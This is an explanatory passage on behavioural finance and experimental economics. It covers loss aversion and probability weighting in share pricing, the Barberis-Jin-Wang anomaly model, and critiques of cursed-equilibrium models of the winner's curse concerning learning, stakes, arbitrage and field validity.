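Suppose a share will be worth $120 or $90 in six months, with equal probability. Ignoring interest, a risk-neutral investor would pay $105. Now take an investor who gives losses 2.25 times the weight of gains, and leave out the other parts of the theory. This investor will pay a price *P* at which the possible gain is 2.25 times the possible loss:

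120 − *P* = 2.25 × (*P* − 90)

The solution is $99.23. If such investors set the price, the share will return 5.8% on average in six months, or about 12% a year.

The result also depends on how often investors check their shares. If the share again rises by $20 or falls by $10 in the next six months, it will be worth $140, $110 or $80 after a year. An investor who counts gains and losses only at the end of the year would pay $102.86, for an average return of 6.9% over the year. Gains and losses partly cancel out over longer periods, so this investor sees a loss less often. In 1995 Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler used this idea, which they called myopic loss aversion, to explain why shares have historically returned so much more than bonds.

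Probability weighting can push prices the other way. A share with a 1% chance of becoming worth $1,000 and a 99% chance of becoming worthless is worth $10 on average. Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives the 1% chance a weight of about 5.5%. Under their full theory, an investor who dislikes losses would still pay up to $15.55 for the share, and at that price would lose 36% on average. The theory therefore predicts high average returns on ordinary risky shares and low ones on shares that resemble lottery tickets.

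Past results also matter, because each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose an investor is $20 down on a share that will next rise or fall by $20. Selling now has a value of −31.4 and waiting −26.2, so the investor holds on in the hope of breaking even. Shares whose owners have lost money may therefore be overpriced, and their later returns too low.

Nicholas Barberis, Lawrence Jin and Baolian Wang combined these effects in a model published in 2021. It predicts a share's average return from how much its returns vary, how skewed they are towards rare large gains, and how much its owners have gained or lost on it. They tested the model on 23 anomalies, well-known patterns in stock returns that standard models do not explain, and found that it helped explain a majority of them.

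This is evidence from real markets, but besides prospect theory, the model has to assume that investors judge each share partly by itself instead of looking only at their total wealth. The right degree of loss aversion is also uncertain, because Chapman and colleagues found many loss-tolerant people. People with high cognitive ability were more often loss-averse, and if they also own more of the stock market, the average person may be a poor guide to the average investor.

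### Learning, stakes and arbitrage

Experiments only partly support critics' frequent argument against behavioural models, that people will learn from their losses. Prices in repeated double auctions converge, and bubbles shrink when the same traders return to the same market. But subjects who bid for the firm 20 times, seeing their results after each round, lowered their average bid only from $57 to $55.

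The feedback in that problem is hard to interpret. A buyer makes a profit whenever the firm is worth more than two thirds of the bid to its owner, which happens in a third of purchases. Someone who bids $55 makes money in about 18% of rounds, loses money in 37% and buys nothing in the rest. Eyster and Rabin add that bidders can often see past bids but not what the winners' purchases were worth. Such bidders would learn to predict bids accurately while staying just as cursed. Eyster and Rabin did find some evidence that experience reduces the problem, so a value of *χ* estimated from beginners will probably be too high for professionals.

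Another objection is that people take more care when more money is at stake. Larger stakes do change some behaviour, but contestants on *The Price Is Right* made mistakes even with large prizes. Harrison's related argument about mistakes that cost little is a fair criticism of experiments that claim to measure people's preferences. It is less relevant to prices, because mistakes that cost each person little can still affect the whole market. With strategic complements, a rational seller sets a price close to everyone else's, so sellers gain little by working out the right one. Higher stakes would give them more reason to work it out, but they would still have an incentive to stay close to the others.

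In the usual arbitrage argument, rational traders buy whatever is too cheap and sell whatever is too expensive until the mispricing disappears. This makes their behaviour a strategic substitute for everyone else's, and Camerer and Fehr's rule then predicts that prices will be about right. This works only if the rational traders have enough money and shares, and if betting against the crowd is their most profitable option. The experts in the bubble experiments ran out of shares to sell. Rational traders may also prefer to join a bubble if they expect to sell before it bursts.

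Arbitrageurs cannot easily profit from correcting some mistakes, such as when one buyer pays too much for a company and the seller keeps the gain. Sellers may also have a reason to keep buyers ignorant. In standard theory, an auctioneer usually gains from a policy of revealing what they know about the good. Eyster and Rabin show that when bidders suffer from the winner's curse, the auctioneer prefers to withhold this information because it would stop the overbidding.

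### Fitted parameters and real markets

Critics can also point out that estimates of *χ* change from one experiment to the next, as estimates of thinking steps and precision do. Eyster and Rabin reply that standard theory also fixes a value of *χ*, at zero. Any single value from just above 0 to 0.6 fitted all the experiments they analysed better than zero did, except in one condition of one experiment.

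That makes zero a poor choice for *χ*, but it does not identify the right value, which a researcher needs to predict behaviour in a new market. Directional predictions are safer. Samuelson suggests testing whether behaviour changes as a theory predicts when conditions change, and the model passes this test across Holt and Sherman's three ranges without an estimate of *χ*. The model also fails in some cases. If the firm were worth 20% less to the buyer than to the owner at every value, no purchase could make sense, but a fully cursed buyer would still bid $20. Eyster and Rabin considered this unlikely and called it a limitation of their approach.

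Doubts about whether laboratory results apply in the field remain the hardest to answer. Samuelson suggests identifying the features of an experiment that seem artificial and varying them, as researchers have done with stakes, countries and experience in the ultimatum game. This can show that a result is robust, but not how large the effect is in a particular industry.

To measure that, researchers have to estimate the same parameters from real transactions. Most studies of real auctions instead assume that bidders avoid the winner's curse, and use that assumption to work out what the goods were worth to them. Economists have commonly read the evidence on bidding for oil fields as showing no curse. Eyster and Rabin thought that some of these studies contained hints of one, and that estimating *χ* with its margin of error could settle the matter. They expected *χ* to be clearly above zero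 in many markets with private information, but did not estimate it themselves.
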